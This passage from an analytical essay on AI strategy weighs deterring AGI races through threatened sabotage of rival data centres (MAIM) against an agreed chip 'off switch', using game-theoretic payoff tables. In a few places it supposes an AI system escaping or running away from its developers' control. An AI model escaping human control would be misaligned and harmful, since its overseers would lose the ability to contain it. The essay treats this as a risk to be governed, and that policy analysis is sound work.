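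A state must also feel threatened enough to risk sabotaging a rival. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition and don't expect a sudden defeat. That may be changing. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But MAIM requires a state to fear permanent domination, which goes further than a fear of hacking.

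A state could be more willing to sabotage a rival's AI facilities if the two were already at war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish during such a war. Sabotage would then widen a war that deterrence had failed to prevent.

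### Whether the threats produce a stable equilibrium

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that nothing like nuclear deterrence can hold in a race to AGI. In its formula for the nuclear case, a state that strikes first has a probability π of disarming its enemy, which is worth V. If it fails, it suffers destruction D. It pays a cost I either way, and waiting is worth about 0. Striking first pays only if:

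V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With a 5 per cent chance of success, D at 1,000 and I at 10, the prize would have to be worth more than 19,200 to justify the risk. The fear of retaliation therefore keeps the peace. But a state that won the AGI race would dominate its rival completely, leaving nobody able to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a fair answer to this, since MAIM is supposed to stop the would-be winner before it wins. A different game makes it easier to see whether MAIM can do so reliably. State A decides whether to bid for superintelligence, and state B decides whether to stay ready to sabotage the bid. B loses 5 units by staying ready. If A bids and B isn't ready, A gains 100 and B loses 100. If A bids and B is ready, B has a 90% chance of stopping the bid, in which case A loses 50.

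| | B is ready | B is not ready |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |
| **A bids** | −35, −15 | 100, −100 |

No cell in this table is stable. If A holds back, B saves money by relaxing. If B relaxes, A does better to bid. B should then get ready again, which makes A better off holding back. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with A bidding about 6 per cent of the time and B ready about 74 per cent of the time. If they choose once a year, the chance of at least one bid in ten years is about 44 per cent.

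The result is better if readiness requires nothing extra of B, because B is then always ready and A always holds back. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest something like this when they say intelligence services and military hackers would prepare such operations anyway as part of their job.

But this depends on A losing a lot when its bid is stopped. If A loses only 10 units, as would follow from the RAND critics' argument, it expects to gain 1 unit by bidding even when B is ready. Both sides then live with constant attempts and sabotage, much as in the war games that Abecassis describes. To deter A, B would have to threaten punishment beyond the loss of the project, which brings back the danger of war. A short warning time would add the fear of being struck first.

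### Resilience as an alternative

By 2026 the RAND critics were proposing strategies of their own. Under Mazarr's, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would watch the other closely, keep pace in the technology, and protect its society and data centres well enough to survive an attack. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM makes striking first the main instrument.

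Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar position in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against AI-enabled military threats, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

Under MAIM, data centres should stay visible and exposed, while Mazarr would hide, scatter and harden them. Hendrycks and Khoja had already warned that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic. Mazarr's resilience approach is also hard to combine with a mutual kill switch, because inspectors can't count hidden chips. It would limit the harm from a rival's runaway AI but give nobody a way to stop that AI.

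### Sabotage and an agreed switch compared

| | Threatened sabotage | Agreed switch |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The attacker decides alone | Both states accept the switch in advance |
| Speed | Needs no negotiation, but may take several attempts | Minutes for one data centre, days for licensed chips |
| Collateral damage | May kill people, spread to other systems or start a war | Stops other work on the same machines |
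| Reversibility | Replacing wrecked hardware can take months or years | Quick to reverse technically, slow if the states disagree |
| Attribution | Often unclear if covert | Clear, unless someone steals the command |
| Incentive to hide | Strong for every important project | Strong mainly for a secret reserve |

The one large advantage of sabotage over an agreed kill switch is that a state can threaten it now, without trusting its rival's engineers or waiting for new chips. If the switch works, it is better in nearly every other way.

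Sabotage and an agreed switch differ most in an accident. If an American AI system escaped, Chinese sabotage of the data centre might destroy the logs the Americans needed to contain it, and the Americans might mistake the sabotage for the start of a war or for the work of the AI itself. With an agreed switch, both sides would know who had stopped what, and the evidence would survive. Sabotage suits cases where a rival is deliberately building something dangerous and refuses to stop.

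The threat of sabotage also encourages secrecy, because a state makes each project safer by hiding it, even one that breaks no rule. An agreed switch would give a state reason to declare most of its chips, since undeclared ones would get no licences and might provoke a dispute.

### From sabotage to a switch, and back again

Barnett and Scher treat a world of threatened sabotage as one possible future and rate its dangers against those of their Off Switch:

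| Danger | Threat of sabotage | Off Switch and halt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | Medium | Low |
| Misuse | Low | Low |
| War between great powers | High | Low |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgements of a halt that works. They think threats could keep AI development slow only if each state can consistently detect and disrupt a dangerous project before its rival gains a decisive advantage. That might take so much cooperation that the result would resemble an Off Switch.

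They therefore ask what would let states move from one to the other. One of their questions is how a laboratory can be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for a rival state to see inside and interfere. Leaving a gap that only a responsible government can use is hard, and it gets harder as AI makes skilled hacking cheaper. A switch avoids this problem, since a laboratory could lock out everyone else and still give its rival an agreed way to stop the chips.

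They also ask how long a state would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or train a model from different starting points. The answers would show how long sabotage would delay a rival. If a strike set a rival back three years, the two governments might have time to negotiate, but after a setback of three months they would probably be planning the next strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard deterrence as a natural route to an agreement. States are unlikely to accept inspections without a strong reason, and the prospect of repeated sabotage may provide one. Both states would also want to be able to verify a promised halt and enforce it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches. Aarne and Petrie suggest another motive, that a lead in AI may reinforce itself until the lagging state can no longer catch up.

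But threats can also spoil the negotiations. A government that had just suffered an attack might be unable to sign anything without appearing to surrender, and Wildeford and Delaney foresee this political problem for Washington. Barnett and Scher ask whether credible promises of non-aggression or a share of AI's benefits could ease the move from threats to an agreement. As a first step, both sides might suspend sabotage of any data centre that accepts inspectors and a trial version of the switch, so that owners could make their sites safer by joining.

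Rival states could return to threatening sabotage more quickly than they reached an agreement. If China found that the United States had secretly removed the locks from its own chips, China would have lost its agreed means of stopping those chips and would probably consider sabotage. A long dispute over renewing licences, or one state's withdrawal from the agreement, could have the same result.

The possibility of sabotage can also help sustain an agreement. In the earlier example with a prize worth 3, a victim needed a probability above 0.54 of stopping a cheat. A switch that works 45 per cent of the time is not enough by itself. If sabotage succeeds in 30 per cent of the cases where the switch fails, the combined probability is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.3, or about 0.62, which is enough as long as the sabotage doesn't start a war that harms the victim more than the breach would.

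Inspections under an agreement would make sabotage easier by revealing where the data centres are. But a state that trusted the switch might let its rival harden data centres against attack, and would then have little to fall back on if the switch failed. It would be wiser to test the switch thoroughly before either side hardened its data centres.
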